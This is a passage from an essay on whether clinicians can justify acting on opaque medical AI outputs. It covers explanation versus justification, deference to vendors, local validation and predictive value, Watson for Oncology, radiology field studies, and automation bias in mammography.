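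But clinicians cannot fully explain their own judgement. Smith's review notes that a patient told they have a melanoma will usually accept a biopsy without asking how the doctor recognised it. John Zerilli and colleagues, whom Hatherley quotes, note that people are often mistaken about what motivated them and make up reasons afterwards. If medicine accepts consultants who cannot fully explain their judgement, it seems unfair to reject a machine for the same limitation.

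The usual reply is that clinicians can question a colleague, who has to answer. This reply works even if many of the answers are rationalisations. Suppose a consultant recommends fluid and gives low blood pressure as the reason. A nurse can object that the patient is on dialysis, and the consultant has to deal with the objection, whatever prompted the recommendation. If the consultant refuses to explain, a regulator can step in. A bare risk score comes with no reasons to object to, and nobody has a professional duty to supply them.

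How much a clinician needs to know about an output also depends on how much it influenced the decision. Blackman and Veerapen stress that clinicians should use AI alongside everything else they know about a patient. If the examination and tests justify the decision by themselves, the clinician can explain it without mentioning the output.

But a system is useful only if it sometimes changes what people do. In Ibrahim and Hudson's case, the woman's vital signs were borderline, and staff delayed a senior review because her score was low. Nobody could justify the delay without justifying reliance on the score. The second premise is therefore true of outputs that change a decision, as long as "accounting for the output" does not mean explaining how the system produced it, a kind of explanation doctors have never had to give for aspirin or blood tests.

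### Explaining an output and justifying its use

In an article reprinted in Hatherley's thesis, Hatherley, Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard distinguish explanation from justification. An explanation describes how someone or something arrived at a judgement, while a justification gives grounds for thinking the judgement is good.

A clinician who does not understand how a sepsis score was produced cannot explain it, but may still be able to justify acting on it. The clinician could cite how well the score has performed in the hospital's own patients, its known weaknesses and the findings on examination. The third premise is therefore true of explanation but often false of justification. Whether a justification is enough depends on who is asking for it and why.

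Hatherley argues that clinicians who rely on opaque systems will often be unable to answer patients' basic questions, such as why one treatment is more likely to help than another, or why they are at particular risk of complications after surgery. Clinicians cannot check the system's reasoning against their own knowledge, so they have little to pass on. Hatherley expects some patients to lose confidence in their clinicians as a result. His thesis cites earlier studies in which patients tended to see clinicians who used decision-support tools as less competent and less thorough than those who did not.

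Hatherley had in mind systems too complex for anyone to understand. When a developer does understand the system, the patient's question has an answer, but the clinician doesn't know it. This is arguably more frustrating for the patient, though easier to fix.

Hatherley is less worried in a later paper, *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* (2025), and doubts that opacity would leave clinicians unable to answer basic questions about diagnosis and treatment. If it did, telling patients about the AI would not help, because the clinician could still only say "the AI told me so". The real fault would be that the output had too much influence on the decision, or that the hospital had adopted the system at all.

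Patients may care less about explanations than philosophers expect. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard cite a citizens' jury whose members were less likely to value interpretability over accuracy in healthcare than in other fields. According to Henrietta Hughes, England's Patient Safety Commissioner, patients want to know when clinicians are using AI, that it supports clinicians rather than replacing them, and that accountability is clear (Healthcare Management, *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*). The MHRA (2026) likewise found that the public expects safety checks, transparency, accountability and human oversight.

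Whether a clinician's explanation is adequate depends largely on what the clinician is proposing. A doctor responding to one of Epic's sepsis alerts could admit that most such alerts are false alarms, but say that a blood test is worthwhile because sepsis can kill quickly. Most people would probably accept that, but few would accept a similar answer as a reason for major surgery. A patient offered surgery would be right to ask what about them had produced the score.

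Professional regulators mostly want clinicians to justify their use of AI. In the GMC's *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies*, doctors are responsible for the decisions they take with AI and should discuss its uncertainties and limitations with patients. The GMC does not ask doctors to explain individual outputs. It expects the people who create, test and update a system to remain responsible for that work once the system is in use.

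Other countries' regulators vary in how much understanding they expect:

- In New Zealand, doctors should be satisfied that a tool is safe and suitable for the patient, according to the Medical Council of New Zealand's *Guidance on using artificial intelligence in patient care*.
- In Ireland, they should assess AI recommendations critically and develop a working knowledge of how the tools function, as Mondaq's *Medical Council Publishes Statement On Use Of AI In Clinical Decision-Making* reports.
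- Malaysia comes closest to the original argument. Its medical council emphasises understanding the technology so that doctors can understand its output and explain decisions to patients, according to MIMS's *AI in healthcare*.

A doctor who used a well-tested system within its known limits would probably satisfy the British and New Zealand regulators, but some clinicians would not meet their requirements. According to Smith, the generalist doctors who used Watson for Oncology in Mongolia followed its suggestions almost every time. Journalists reported that no outside experts had critically reviewed the system. The doctors could not explain its recommendations and had no independent evidence to justify following them.

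An inquiry into a patient's death or injury needs to find out what went wrong so that it does not happen again. The score's good performance in tests may be enough to clear a nurse of wrongdoing, but it would not explain why the score was low for a woman who was developing septic shock. Unless someone finds out the beta-blocker's role, the same thing could happen to the next patient who takes one. Ibrahim and Hudson note that a system like the one in their example could meet existing requirements for technical validation and still leave investigators unable to reconstruct what happened.

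Somebody therefore has to explain the output to the inquiry, but it need not be the clinician. Under the GMC's rules, a doctor must report incidents in which software puts a patient at risk, and must contribute to reviews and investigations. The developer is much better placed to explain the output. If the developer cooperates, an inquiry can do its job even if nobody on the ward understood the system.

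### When a vendor could explain but declines

Ibrahim and Hudson argue that uncertainty is unavoidable in medicine, but that opaque systems exist because someone chose to build and buy them. In what they call "epistemic limitation", doctors often do not know why a patient got worse, but others can still examine how the doctors made their decisions. They use "structural opacity" for systems whose design prevents anyone from giving a meaningful explanation.

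They conclude that there should be a presumption against using uninterpretable systems in high-risk care if they will foreseeably prevent clinicians from justifying themselves to patients. The demand for an explanation should become stricter as the possible harm grows, and also depend on how reversible the decision is, how much freedom the clinician keeps and how vulnerable the patients are. An opaque system for emergency triage is unacceptable, but one that predicts missed appointments is acceptable because the worst result is a wasted reminder or a gap in the schedule.

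They want an explanation that identifies the main clinical features behind the output, describes the reasoning in medical terms, and gives the system's known limits or error rates for patients with that presentation. For the woman with sepsis, the explanation might be that her normal heart rate had kept the score low and that the score was unreliable in people taking beta-blockers. Clinicians would not need to understand the underlying mathematics.

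One objection is that an opaque system might save more lives. Ibrahim and Hudson reply that medicine also depends on accountability, autonomy and trust. They accept that some high-performing models may be worth using despite their limited transparency, but they also call explainability and auditability "non-negotiable" for high-risk systems. These views are hard to reconcile. If no benefit could outweigh the presumption against opaque systems, it would be a ban, and patients might die because of it. It makes more sense to require the hospital to show that the system brings a large benefit that an interpretable alternative could not match.

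Their example may not fit their definition of structural opacity. They describe such opacity as intrinsic to a system's architecture, but in their example the vendor refuses to disclose the architecture and the weights. The system might be as simple as the worked sepsis score. If so, the vendor could explain the woman's result in a few minutes but has made a commercial decision not to.

The presumption should still apply, because it is based on the effect on clinicians and patients. A doctor who cannot explain what happened is in the same position whether the explanation is impossible or confidential. The case against the system is arguably stronger when the vendor withholds the explanation, since the vendor cannot defend the secrecy by claiming that a simpler model would be less accurate. If the vendor is worried that competitors would copy its work, it should disclose the details in confidence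 to the hospital or an investigator rather than withhold them entirely.

The remedy also differs, since an intrinsically opaque system might need a new design, while a secretive vendor only needs to share what it knows. Ibrahim and Hudson want the law to require vendors to provide the tools for a full audit after a patient is harmed. Hospitals could already make this a condition of purchase. A nurse has no such bargaining power, so the presumption should apply mainly to the hospital's decision to buy the system.

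British policy is moving in this direction. The government has accepted the recommendations of the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, according to the MHRA's *What the National Commission’s recommendations mean for you* (2026). They include clearer arrangements for sharing information about a system's performance and safety throughout its life, as Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare* explains. In *AI In Healthcare* (2026), the law firm Mills & Reeve expects that manufacturers may increasingly have to supply model cards, short summaries of what a model is for and how it performs. But accepting the recommendations did not immediately change the law, according to Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026). For now, a vendor that declines to explain its product may not be breaking any rule unless its contract requires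 an explanation.

### The argument that survives

The original argument would rule out too much, including most laboratory tests. A narrower version avoids this problem:

1. A clinician must be able to justify each decision to the people entitled to ask about it.
2. If an output changes a decision, the clinician must be able to justify relying on it for that patient.
3. The clinician cannot do so without good evidence that the system works for similar patients in that setting, and some knowledge of when it fails.

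A clinician without that evidence and knowledge therefore may not let an output change a decision. Before a hospital introduces a system in high-risk care, it should also make sure that somebody will be able and willing to explain the outputs if a patient is harmed.

This version would allow a nurse to examine a patient in response to a well-tested sepsis alert. It would not allow staff to rely on a low score to delay care for a patient on beta-blockers if nobody had checked how well the score works in such patients.

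It also requires clinicians to judge whether the evidence is good enough, which is difficult. Smith found nothing in the literature on how a clinician could tell whether a system's validation was appropriate. Few doctors or nurses have the time, data or training to test a system themselves, so most will have to rely on someone else's assessment.

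## Whether trust in the developer can replace understanding

A nurse who doesn't understand how a sepsis score is produced might say that the company's engineers do. *I don't think people are ready to trust these algorithms*, an interview study about diagnosing rare diseases, cites a suggestion by Starke and colleagues that trusting a medical AI system can simply mean trusting the people who develop and regulate it. The study's interviewees thought this trust was important but said they also needed to trust the tool's performance. A company may understand its product thoroughly and still have little evidence of how well it works in a particular hospital.

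### Relying on someone else's reasons

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that a person can have good reasons to believe something without evidence for it. Most people who believe that smoking causes lung cancer have never read the studies, but they have good reasons to think that experts did the necessary research. Hardwig thought such a belief could be rational even if the layperson could never do the research or understand its results. Otherwise, most beliefs in any complex society would be irrational.

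Scientists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it.

Hardwig concluded that laypeople should usually defer to experts instead of making up their own minds. A patient who asks the family doctor which local cardiologist is best is still deferring to an expert. A chain of experts relying on one another has to end with someone who has the evidence.

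A nurse trusts the hospital, and the hospital trusts the vendor. If the vendor has never tested the system on patients like the hospital's, none of them has evidence that it works for those patients. Reading every weight in the model does not provide that evidence, as the history of Epic's first sepsis model shows.

A clinician is also not a layperson in Hardwig's sense. The developer is the expert on the software but has never seen the patient, whom the clinician can examine. Hardwig's argument therefore supports deferring to the developer about how the score works, and perhaps about how accurate it was in tests, but not about whether this patient has sepsis.

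Hardwig also accepted some reasons for refusing to defer to an expert, who may have a stake in the outcome, refuse to admit a mistake or cover for colleagues. These doubts matter more to laypeople than to other experts, who can check the arguments for themselves, so they should matter a good deal to a clinician hearing a vendor's claims about its own product.

### Goldman's five tests

Hardwig described a layperson's trust in experts as at least partly blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thought laypeople could often do better. He considered five kinds of evidence they could use to choose between two experts who disagree: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and similar appraisals, interests and biases, and track records. A clinician usually hears from only one vendor, but can still use the same kinds of evidence to judge its claims.

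Goldman called an expert's statements "esoteric" if only experts can check them and "exoteric" if laypeople can too. A clinician probably cannot check whether a developer chose a good training method, but can check whether the developer's definition of sepsis matches the hospital's, or whether its tests included patients on dialysis.

Laypeople can also watch how well each expert answers the other's objections. Goldman warned that quick, smooth answers may only show debating skill. A sales presentation is polished and usually has no one arguing the other side, so a hospital should bring someone who can, such as a data scientist who has read the test results.

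The agreement of other experts counts only if they are at least partly independent. Goldman showed this with Bayes' theorem. Let H be the claim that a tool works well. If hospital X endorses the tool, the odds of H are multiplied by

P(X endorses | H) / P(X endorses | not H)

An endorsement from hospital Y then multiplies the odds by

P(Y endorses | X endorses, H) / P(Y endorses | X endorses, not H)

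Suppose hospital X tests tools carefully and would endorse 80% of good ones and 20% of bad ones. Its endorsement multiplies the odds that a tool is good by four. If hospital Y runs its own independent tests and is just as careful, its endorsement multiplies the odds by four again, or 16 in all. But if Y buys whatever X buys, it is equally likely to follow X whether the tool is good or bad, so its endorsement adds no evidence. A list of several hundred customers is therefore weak evidence unless some of them tested the product themselves.

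Credentials offer limited help because software developers usually have no professional licence. The nearest equivalent is a regulator's clearance of the product. Zahran, Fuqha and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology*, note that several stroke-imaging products have US clearance for defined uses, but that clearance does not show that they are superior in all hospitals or patient groups.

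Their review also gives an example of how performance can fall in new settings. A system that screened for Parkinson's disease from speech had an area under the curve of 0.89 on a random part of the original data, but 0.82 and 0.78 in two new clinical groups.

A vendor's interests are easy to identify. Goldman cites research on economic analyses of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. This difference could have arisen without anyone lying, because interests can also distort sincere opinions. For the same reason, a clinician should probably discount a vendor's own figures, at least until someone else has reproduced them.

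Goldman considered bias across a whole field a greater problem because outsiders find it harder to spot. Medical AI may have such a bias towards easy tests. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, a review of the research, found external or multicentre validation in only 5.5% of the records in its main analysis, and randomised evaluation in 5.8%. If hardly any developers test their systems outside the place where they built them, a vendor that has not done so will not stand out.

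Goldman thought track records might be a layperson's best evidence about which experts to trust. Anyone can check whether an astronomer predicted an eclipse correctly, even without knowing how to predict one. Clinical staff can likewise check a sepsis score's record without understanding its formula, since they often find out within days whether a patient had sepsis.

A clinical AI's track record is harder to interpret than an astronomer's. Early treatment may prevent the deterioration that the system predicted, which makes a correct alert look like a false one. Nobody notices the cases it missed unless someone looks for them. A new version of the software also needs a new record.

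Shared records of failures are also recent. According to *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors* (Taylor, 2026), ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, opened its reporting network to AI errors in August 2026. Such reports can show how a system fails, but working out how often it fails also requires a count of the times it worked.

### Computational reliabilism

Goldman is also known for process reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Someone with good eyesight is justified in believing there is a tree outside without knowing how vision works. In *Grounds for trust* (2019), Durán and Formanek applied this theory to computer simulations and called their version computational reliabilism. On this view, researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy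 results most of the time.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, extended this to medicine. They imagine an opaque system that calculates chemotherapy doses. Staff are justified in trusting a dose if the system is reliable, even though nobody can follow the calculation. Durán and Jongsma take over four indicators of reliability from the earlier paper:

- **Verification and validation:** developers compare the system's results with known solutions and with real data.
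- **Robustness analysis:** researchers check whether a result reflects something real or is a by-product of how they built the model.
- **A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations:** developers keep methods that have worked and abandon those that have failed.
- **Expert knowledge:** people who know the field judge the system and its results.

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) reorganised the indicators into three types: technical performance, such as accuracy; scientific practice, including whether the system's concepts make sense; and social indicators, which cover debate, replication and other outside scrutiny.

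Durán uses a neural network to show why accuracy is not enough. Two computer scientists, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, trained it in 2016 to classify people as criminals or non-criminals from about 1,850 identity photographs. Its area under the curve was 0.95. Durán argues that the researchers still had no justification for believing that anyone was a criminal because of their face, since criminality depends on laws and social conditions. Epic's first sepsis model had a milder version of the same problem, because the company had identified sepsis cases from billing codes.

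Durán and Jongsma doubt that explanations can justify trust in a system. If a second program produces a post hoc explanation of the first one's output, people need a reason to trust the second program, which may be just as opaque. This is a good argument against relying on post hoc explanations, but not against publishing the formula of a simple sepsis score, because the formula is the system itself. Durán and Jongsma also suggest adding transparency to computational reliabilism's list of indicators. A developer that already understands its system therefore cannot use computational reliabilism as an excuse for withholding the explanation.

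### Reliable for whom?

A tool can be reliable for a population but not for a particular patient. Suppose a tool detects sepsis in 80 of every 100 patients who have it. Of those 100 patients, 20 take beta-blockers, and the tool detects sepsis in 12 of them, or 60%. It detects sepsis in 68 of the other 80, or 85%. The developer can truthfully advertise a sensitivity of 80%, but that figure is too high for patients on beta-blockers.

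*From understanding to justifying*, which applies computational reliabilism to forensic science, explains that the theory allows for occasional mistakes as long as the algorithm is reliable overall. That is reasonable for a researcher who will use thousands of results, but less so for a patient who gets only one.

The tool's reliability is hard to measure for a particular patient, because the more closely a group resembles the patient, the fewer people it contains. A defender could say that reliability should be measured in patients on beta-blockers, but the patient may also be 90 years old and have kidney disease. Doctors have the same difficulty when they apply a drug trial to an individual.

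A system's reliability gives a clinician a reason to accept its output, but other facts can override that reason. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) takes this view, treating a reliable system's outputs as acceptable inputs to action and further deliberation. A nurse can start from the system's score and set it aside for a patient on beta-blockers, provided someone has explained how the drug affects the score.

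Another objection is that clinicians may not know whether a system meets the indicators. For a strict reliabilist this doesn't matter, because the system's reliability is enough to justify the belief. But clinicians have to give reasons to patients and regulators, and the system's reliability is a weak reason if they had no way of knowing about it. Durán acknowledges that limited access to some indicators affects what people can claim about an algorithm's reliability.

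*Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* offers a stricter test, under which confidence in a system is justified only if it comes from a reliable way of assessing systems. By this standard, a nurse who trusts every tool the hospital installs may be justified if the hospital is good at rejecting bad ones, but not if it installs whatever its records company offers, even when a particular tool happens to be good.

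Even a clinician who had all the information would not know how much is enough. In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), Durán and Jongsma say they did not mean to give a complete list of indicators or rank them. That flexibility makes sense in a general theory, but it leaves open whether a system that has excellent results at one hospital but has not been tested elsewhere is reliable enough to use.

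Durán and Jongsma also accept that a justified belief does not by itself justify an action. They describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. Two doctors can both believe the algorithm and, to be safe, act differently. One gives antibiotics immediately, while the other waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear, starting with this gap between believing and acting.

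### A specialist, a laboratory and a vendor

Clinicians already defer to specialists and laboratories, so deferring to a software vendor may seem no different. Gundersen and Bærøe (2022), in *The Future Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, call one version of this idea the "ordinary evidence model". In this model, once trials have shown that a system works and regulators have approved it, doctors can treat its output like any other medical evidence without knowing how its designers made it.

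Gundersen and Bærøe reject the model, partly because doctors have no control over the development of the system and may have no assurance that anyone else oversaw it properly. In their view, doctors who recommend treatment based on such a system, which they cannot fully account for, are asking patients for blind trust.

Specialists and laboratories also ask for trust, but different safeguards support it. The table gives the usual arrangements, which vary between countries.

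| | Specialist | Laboratory | Software vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers a clinician's questions? | The specialist, who can also examine the patient | The pathologist or scientist on duty | Often a support desk, by way of the hospital |
| Who has a licence? | The specialist | The pathologist, and often the laboratory itself | Rarely any individual, though some products need clearance |
| Who checks the work? | Colleagues, the employer and the regulator | Inspectors and outside testing schemes | Often only the vendor and its customers |
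| Who gains financially? | The specialist, if fees depend on the treatment | The laboratory, if it charges for each test | The vendor, from sales and renewals |

The specialist is the easiest to question and can change a recommendation within a minute. A vendor's support desk may be able to explain what a score means, but it is unlikely to discuss a particular patient overnight.

Laboratories have the most useful safeguard for comparison. In the United States, any laboratory that runs more than the simplest tests must take part in proficiency testing, in which an outside body sends it samples and grades its results. A doctor can trust the laboratory without understanding its machines because someone else regularly checks its accuracy. Hospitals could similarly check a sepsis score by running it on past patients whose diagnoses they know.

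The vendor does have one advantage over the specialist, in that a well-tested tool might have a better-documented record of accuracy. Hospitals seldom measure how often an individual specialist's diagnoses are right, whereas a vendor can test its software on thousands of past cases in an afternoon.

Surgeons and vendors also have different financial interests. A surgeon who charges for operations may gain from recommending one to a particular patient. A vendor usually gains nothing from giving that patient a high score, but gains a great deal if hospitals believe its accuracy figures. Clinicians therefore have more reason to suspect financial bias in those figures than in an individual alert.

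### The same tool in two hospitals

Accuracy figures can mislead even when they are correct. Suppose a vendor correctly says its tool has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% wherever it is used. One hospital uses it in a unit where 20% of patients have the condition, and another uses it on general wards where 2% do. The table shows the results for 1,000 patients at each hospital.

| | 20% have the condition | 2% have the condition |
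|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 200 | 20 |
| Correct alerts | 160 | 16 |
| False alerts | 80 | 98 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 67% | 14% |
| Missed cases | 40 | 4 |
| Risk for a patient with no alert | 5% | 0.5% |

An alert is probably right at the first hospital and probably wrong at the second, although the tool and the vendor's claim are the same at both. A nurse at the second hospital who understood every line of the code would still not know that six in seven alerts were false, because that depends on how common the condition is among the hospital's patients.

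The share of alerts that are correct is called the positive predictive value. With sensitivity *s*, specificity *c* and prevalence *p* (the share of patients with the condition), it is

*sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*))

A hospital that knows its own prevalence could therefore calculate what share of alerts would be correct without testing the tool, but only if the vendor's sensitivity and specificity hold there. If sensitivity fell to 60% and specificity to 80% on the general wards, the tool would give 12 correct alerts and 196 false ones, so only 6% would be correct. The hospital could discover this drop only by validating the tool on its own patients.

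A clinician deciding how seriously to take an alert therefore needs local results more than an explanation of how the tool works. The explanation is more useful for working out which patients the tool is likely to get wrong.

A large hospital's data scientists, a university partner or the head office of a hospital group can run such a test. The vendor can also run it on the hospital's records, but it would then be evaluating its own product. A single nurse or doctor cannot run it, because they see too few cases and have no list of the ones the tool missed.

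Small hospitals have a harder time measuring a tool's accuracy. At a prevalence of 2%, 1,000 patients include only about 20 cases. If the tool detects 16 of them, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. Checking the tool's 114 alerts would give a better idea of how many are false, but estimating how many cases it misses takes far more patients. Small hospitals with similar patients may need to pool their results.

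### How often hospitals test what they buy

Most American hospitals that use predictive AI buy at least some of it. According to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, 66% of the 2,203 hospitals in a 2025 survey used predictive AI. Of those, 74% had models from the company that supplied their electronic records, 68% had models from other companies, and 55% had developed some themselves.

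Many hospitals using these tools in 2023 had not tested them properly. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* describes a survey that year of more than 2,400 hospitals, 65% of which used AI or predictive models. Of the hospitals using them, 61% had checked accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked for bias.

Later figures are higher. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a US government report, found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI within their electronic records in 2024. According to Healthcare Dive, the report also found that 82% of hospitals using predictive AI had evaluated it for accuracy, 74% had evaluated it for bias, and 79% had evaluated or monitored it after introducing it.

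Some of the apparent improvement may come from how researchers counted. The survey asks hospitals what proportion of their predictive AI they have evaluated, so a hospital that tested one tool out of ten could count as evaluating its AI or not, depending on the cutoff. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* counted only hospitals that had evaluated most or all of their predictive AI. The answers are also self-reported, and a hospital can say it evaluated a tool even if it did so poorly.

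TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers* reports on interviews with 27 American healthcare leaders in May and June 2026. Of the organisations that had introduced other companies' AI tools, 92% said they evaluated them, but only 44% of the leaders had a dedicated platform or environment for testing. Most used analytics tools from their records company or another vendor. The leaders also meant different things by "validation". Some checked that a tool fitted into the working day, while others tracked its accuracy, bias and safety over time. The sample was small, and the most common tools wrote clinical notes rather than predicting illness, but a clinician who hears that the hospital has validated a tool should ask what the hospital checked.

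Hospitals with fewer resources do less local testing of AI. In 2024, large and medium-sized hospitals, urban hospitals and those belonging to a larger system were more likely to report local evaluation, according to *Predictive AI adoption climbs as hospitals tighten governance*. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* also reports less evaluation at rural hospitals and those serving deprived areas in the 2023 data. These hospitals may also differ most from the places where developers test their products, in which case the clinicians who most need local results are the least likely to get them.

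### What a clinician can verify

Deferring to a developer is reasonable under four conditions:

1. Someone has tested the current version on similar patients, using a sensible definition of the condition, and it did well enough for the decision at hand.
2. The testers were free to report a bad result.
3. Somebody who understands the system has told clinicians when it tends to fail, and will answer questions about it.
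4. Nothing about this patient suggests that the output is wrong.

Only the last of these is mainly for the clinician to check, and even that is difficult without knowing the system's weaknesses. In their reply to critics, Durán and Jongsma similarly say that doctors should at least be able to judge whether an output is reasonable and understand the input data and its quality, but they do not expect doctors to be programmers as well.

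A clinician can partly verify the third condition by asking a question and seeing whether anyone answers. The first two depend on other people's work, so the clinician can only ask the hospital who tested the system, when, on which patients, and how many of its alerts were right. The clinician would still be relying on someone else, but on someone who has evidence about the patients being treated. If nobody at the hospital can answer, the clinician has no good reason to let the output change a decision, however well the developer understands the system.

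## What an experienced clinician can check without understanding the system

A clinician who can't find out how well a system performs can still draw on their own medical knowledge. A senior doctor can judge a junior colleague's treatment plan by whether it suits the patient, without asking how the junior arrived at it. On this view, an expert also doesn't need to know how a clinical AI system works to accept its good recommendations, reject the bad ones, and give ordinary medical reasons for doing so.

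This depends on experts being able to recognise bad recommendations. It is also little help to clinicians who use a system because they lack the expertise.

### Watson for Oncology

Staff using IBM's Watson for Oncology entered a patient's details, and the program listed cancer treatments in green (recommended), orange (alternatives) and red (not recommended). Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care* reprints a 2017 investigation of the product by Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz, of the health news site STAT.

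Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in Busan, South Korea, said the program recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy, for some patients whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes. Doctors there normally gave taxanes only when the cancer had spread to the nodes. The program cited a study showing that a taxane worked, but the patients in that study had cancer in their lymph nodes. Kang could see that the evidence did not fit these patients, but he could not find out why the program had recommended the drug.

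The generalists in Mongolia worked at a hospital with no cancer specialists. Nan Chen, whose company owned most of the hospital, estimated that they followed almost all of the program's suggestions. Chen thought this showed the product at its best, because patients were getting expert advice they would otherwise have gone without. Chen may be right, since a generalist's own choice of chemotherapy could easily have been worse. But a generalist would have been much less likely than Kang to notice a problem with the taxane.

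Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York had trained the program to make its recommendations, and it searched the medical literature separately for studies to display beside them. Kang was confused because the study on the screen was not the reason for the recommendation. A surgeon who knew this could have asked why doctors in New York might prefer a taxane for such a patient.

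IBM knew about more serious problems. STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) describes two mid-2017 presentations in which the deputy health chief of IBM's Watson Health division said that only one or two doctors had trained the system for each type of cancer, using invented patients. The number of training cases ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer. IBM executives were publicly saying that the advice came from real patients' data.

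According to the presentations, customers and IBM's medical specialists had found several unsafe recommendations. In one, the program suggested chemotherapy with bevacizumab for a man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. Bevacizumab carries a warning that it can cause fatal bleeding and that doctors should not give it to patients with serious bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed this case came from testing and did not involve a real patient. It also defended using invented cases, saying old records do not always reflect the newest standards of care. The documents did not mention any harm to patients.

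Most oncologists would probably have rejected the bevacizumab. They would have had more trouble noticing that a recommendation reflected one or two doctors' preferences, because such a recommendation could still look like reasonable treatment.

Most of the research on the product measured how often it agreed with doctors. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, a systematic review, found 26 studies in which agreement ranged from 23% to 96%. These figures do not show who was right when the program and the doctors disagreed. According to one of the IBM presentations, the design of such studies also made negative findings unlikely.

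Local doctors could settle some disagreements with the program without knowing anything about how it works. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* cites a Chinese review in which the program agreed with doctors on 79% of breast cancer cases, and cost was the main reason for disagreement. Doctors in China know what their patients can afford, unlike the New York specialists who trained the program.

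Outsiders could also test the program without seeing inside it. In the Netherlands, Keikes, Medlock and colleagues (2018), in *The first steps in the evaluation of a "black-box" decision support tool*, published a protocol for evaluating the content of its advice, because nobody knew whether that advice matched guidelines or was valid in other settings. IBM said in 2018 that 230 hospitals were using the product. By July 2021 the company had shelved it, according to Lohr (2021), in *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?*

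### Three radiology departments

Kang's experience suggests that specialists can notice when advice doesn't fit, but a field study at a large American teaching hospital shows that they do not always check. For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) followed 40 radiologists in three departments for ten months in 2019, observing them for more than 500 hours and recording over 1,000 diagnoses.

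Each department's AI tool used neural networks, had performed well in published research and gave no reasons for its results. The radiologists formed their own view before looking at the tool's result. In all three departments, their view differed from the tool's result in most cases.

Only the lung specialists regularly used the results. Their tool circled possible nodules (small growths that may be cancer) on CT scans. When it circled something they had not noticed, they zoomed in, scrolled through the neighbouring slices, changed the contrast and compared the area with older scans. One radiologist accepted two of three unexpected circles and rejected the third.

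The breast specialists mostly ignored their tool. They each read images from more than 100 patients a day, spending less than three minutes on each patient, and the tool often marked areas they had already judged normal. The absence of a mark could not easily reassure them either. One radiologist explained that if an area looked worrying, the tool's failure to mark it was no reason to skip a biopsy.

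The third department estimated children's bone age by comparing an X-ray of the hand with pictures in a textbook. The pictures were a year apart, but the tool gave ages such as 11 years and 8 months. When the radiologists disagreed with it, they could only look at the same X-ray and textbook again, and they rarely changed their minds. Many of these disagreements may not have mattered, because in published tests the tool had agreed with specialists over 95% of the time on whether a child's bone age was normal.

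Experience does not explain the difference between the departments. All the radiologists were highly trained, and Lebovitz and colleagues saw junior and senior staff use the tools in similar ways. But the lung specialists could examine a suspicious area from many angles, and they thought the tool detected things they missed. The breast specialists had little time for such checks, and the bone-age specialists had little other evidence to examine.

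The study lacked the patients' long-term outcomes, so it did not show who made better diagnoses. The breast specialists may have been right to ignore a tool that gave so many false alarms, and the lung specialists may sometimes have accepted circles around harmless tissue.

Mammogram readers faced similar problems with older software. *'Repairing' the Machine* (Hartswood, Procter and colleagues, 2003) describes how readers in a British trial used a program that put prompts on suspicious areas. Many prompts were false. Readers looked at the image for something that might have triggered the prompt, such as a harmless calcium deposit, and dismissed the prompt once they found it.

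Readers' explanations for the program's prompts allowed them to keep working with a tool that was often wrong, but these explanations were guesses about how it worked. A reader who wrongly assumed the program was reacting to a harmless deposit could have dismissed a prompt that deserved attention.

Colleagues can correct such misunderstandings by talking. Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield (2022), in *Holding AI to Account*, point out that a person who sees an explanation fail can rephrase it until the listener understands. The reader of a mammogram cannot have this exchange with a prompt, so the reader has to supply the explanation.

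### Experience and wrong suggestions

Experiments can test whether experts recognise bad advice, because the researchers know which advice is wrong. The main worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it conflicts with one's own correct judgement or other evidence.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had in fact written them. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly:

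| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

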